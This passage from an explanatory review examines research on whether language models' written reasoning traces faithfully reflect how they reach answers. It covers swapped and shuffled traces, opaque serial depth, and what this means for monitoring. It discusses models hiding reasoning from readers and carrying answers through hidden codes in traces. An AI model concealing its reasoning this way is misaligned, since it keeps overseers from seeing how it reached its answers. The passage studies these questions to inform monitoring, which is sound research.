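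The two groups differ mainly in what they recommend. Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop looking for meaning in traces and instead verify the solutions directly. Barez and colleagues want better tests of faithfulness, and would keep using traces for communication and monitoring in the meantime. For Barez and colleagues, mismatches between traces and answers are a reason not to accept a trace as an explanation without such tests.

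Another objection is that these models write wrong traces because researchers trained them to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect other models to behave differently: training a model to predict human writing pushes it to use words with their usual meanings. Reinforcement learning for correct answers adds a different pressure. They expect it to be weaker in current models, though it could make traces harder to interpret if developers greatly increase this kind of training. They also expect that fine-tuning could eventually teach a model to hide its reasoning. Their view is therefore consistent with a model writing irrelevant text after training on irrelevant text.

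Corrupted-trace experiments show that a right answer after a well-formed trace doesn't always come from the steps in the trace. They can't show how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text. A model trained only on valid traces is more informative about that, because it still writes invalid ones.

### Tasks that require written steps

Other researchers study the limits of what a network can compute. If a task needs more consecutive computation than the network can do without writing, its right answers can't have bypassed the trace. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier proofs that, without written steps, transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed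 number of stages, with many operations running in parallel at each stage. Written steps let these transformers carry out long serial calculations.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use opaque serial depth to measure how long a computation can run without an interpretable step. At the longest input each model accepts, their upper limit is 4,490 elementary operations for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure with a specific standard for what counts as an interpretable step. Across open-weight models, this measure correlates strongly with the number of layers and has grown only slowly in recent years. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have little effect on it. It therefore describes how much unwritten reasoning a model could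 do, but not whether the model used that capacity for a particular answer.

If a task exceeds the limit and a model still solves it far more often than chance, the written tokens must have carried results from one stage of the computation to the next. This contradicts the claim that the whole answer came from a computation outside the trace. However, the trace may still be incorrect or unreadable. As Puduppully and colleagues write, "a trace being necessary does not make it correct", so someone monitoring a model could read a necessary trace and see a wrong derivation.

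Even an interpretable trace may give only part of the explanation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare each written token to a snapshot of the computation. Their example is a text diffusion model, a language model that repeatedly revises a whole passage. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader learns that the model's best guess changed, but not why. They argue that ordinary language models often explain more because they imitate human reasoning, which includes reasons as well as results.

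It's difficult to tell when a real task exceeds the limit. The published figures are upper limits on very small operations, and no one can convert them into a number of steps in a word problem. Failure without a trace isn't reliable evidence that a task exceeds the limit either. In the maze experiments, the small no-trace baseline usually failed, but a network of the same design usually succeeded after writing search records that didn't describe the maze, so it can't have needed a correct written search.

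Barez and colleagues accept that written steps can be a necessary part of the computation on complex tasks. They suggest assessing faithfulness task by task, because the same model might use its trace to reach the answer on one problem but not on another.

### Swapped traces

The argument is strongest for swapped traces. Three steps about canned peas and canned broth don't lead to the number of bones in a shark, and the model is too accurate on short problems to be guessing. It must have worked out the answer in a way the trace doesn't describe, so it is a mistake to read the trace as an explanation of the answer.

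The answer could depend on the trace through a hidden code, though such a code would not make the trace a good explanation. The two canned-peas traces that Puduppully and colleagues print use different letters for their three quantities: b, p and m in one, and b, J and p in the other. A single letter could encode one of 23 possible answers. But according to the loss argument, ordinary training on randomly swapped traces does not reward the model for learning such a code. This argument is weaker for the maze model after reinforcement learning, which could have rewarded a useful code.

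The conclusion about swapped traces is well supported but modest, because researchers trained the model to write about something other than the problem, and it did. The experiment's new finding is that the model could still learn to solve short problems. On long word problems, the model got so few answers right beyond lucky guesses that there is little for the argument to explain.

### Shuffled traces

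A shuffled trace can fail every check and still lead to the answer. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffle 30% of the sentences in the manatee problem, the first two of its five sentences become a block of scrambled tokens. It contains the letters w and A and the numbers 18, 3 and 21, with nothing to show how they fit together. Three intact sentences follow:

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
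| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

The checker rejects this trace because A and w have no readable definitions. A person can still see from the intact sentences that A is 21 and w is 18, and can follow the calculation to 14, but the trace no longer shows where those two values came from.

This is a training example, but the model learned to write traces of the same form. It does much better than the no-trace baseline, which suggests that it uses what it writes. Its traces are arguably incomplete, because the opening hides part of the calculation. But the checker's verdict isn't evidence that the readable part misreports how the model got its answer. The idea of a trace as computational state fits this case well without requiring a secret code, since the numbers seem to keep their ordinary meanings.

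When every sentence is shuffled, the trace has no steps to follow, so it is neither a true nor a false account of the computation. The model also does worse than the no-trace baseline at every problem length, and the answers it still gets right may have little to do with the trace.

### Clean models on hard problems

Training on corrupted traces can't explain the clean model's errors. But on the hardest problems, about half of its invalid traces before right answers contain only harmless errors, so a wrong trace before a right answer isn't enough to show unfaithful reasoning.

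A few of the others do show a computation that the trace leaves out. In a problem about the organs of ocean animals, the model had to multiply 14 woodpeckers by the number of organs in each. That number is 0, but the trace never calculates it. The model instead wrote the letter q, which stood for 13, and then used 0 in the multiplication. Using 13, with correct arithmetic from there, would have given a final answer of 8, but the model gave the correct answer, 19.

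The 0 can't have come from the trace's value for q. The model may have worked out the 0 without writing down how, or it may have guessed, since 0 is a very common value in these problems. Either way, the trace omits or misreports the source of one number. The later steps use the written result of the multiplication, so the final answer may still depend on the trace. This small case of silent error correction is better evidence against one step than against the whole trace.

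Puduppully and colleagues conclude from the clean model that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning. They also conclude that traces reliable on familiar problems may be less reliable on harder ones, even if nothing in training encouraged the model to conceal anything. The checker could not parse many traces, and the researchers don't report how many of these still lead to the right answer when a person follows them, so it's unclear whether the argument applies at all.
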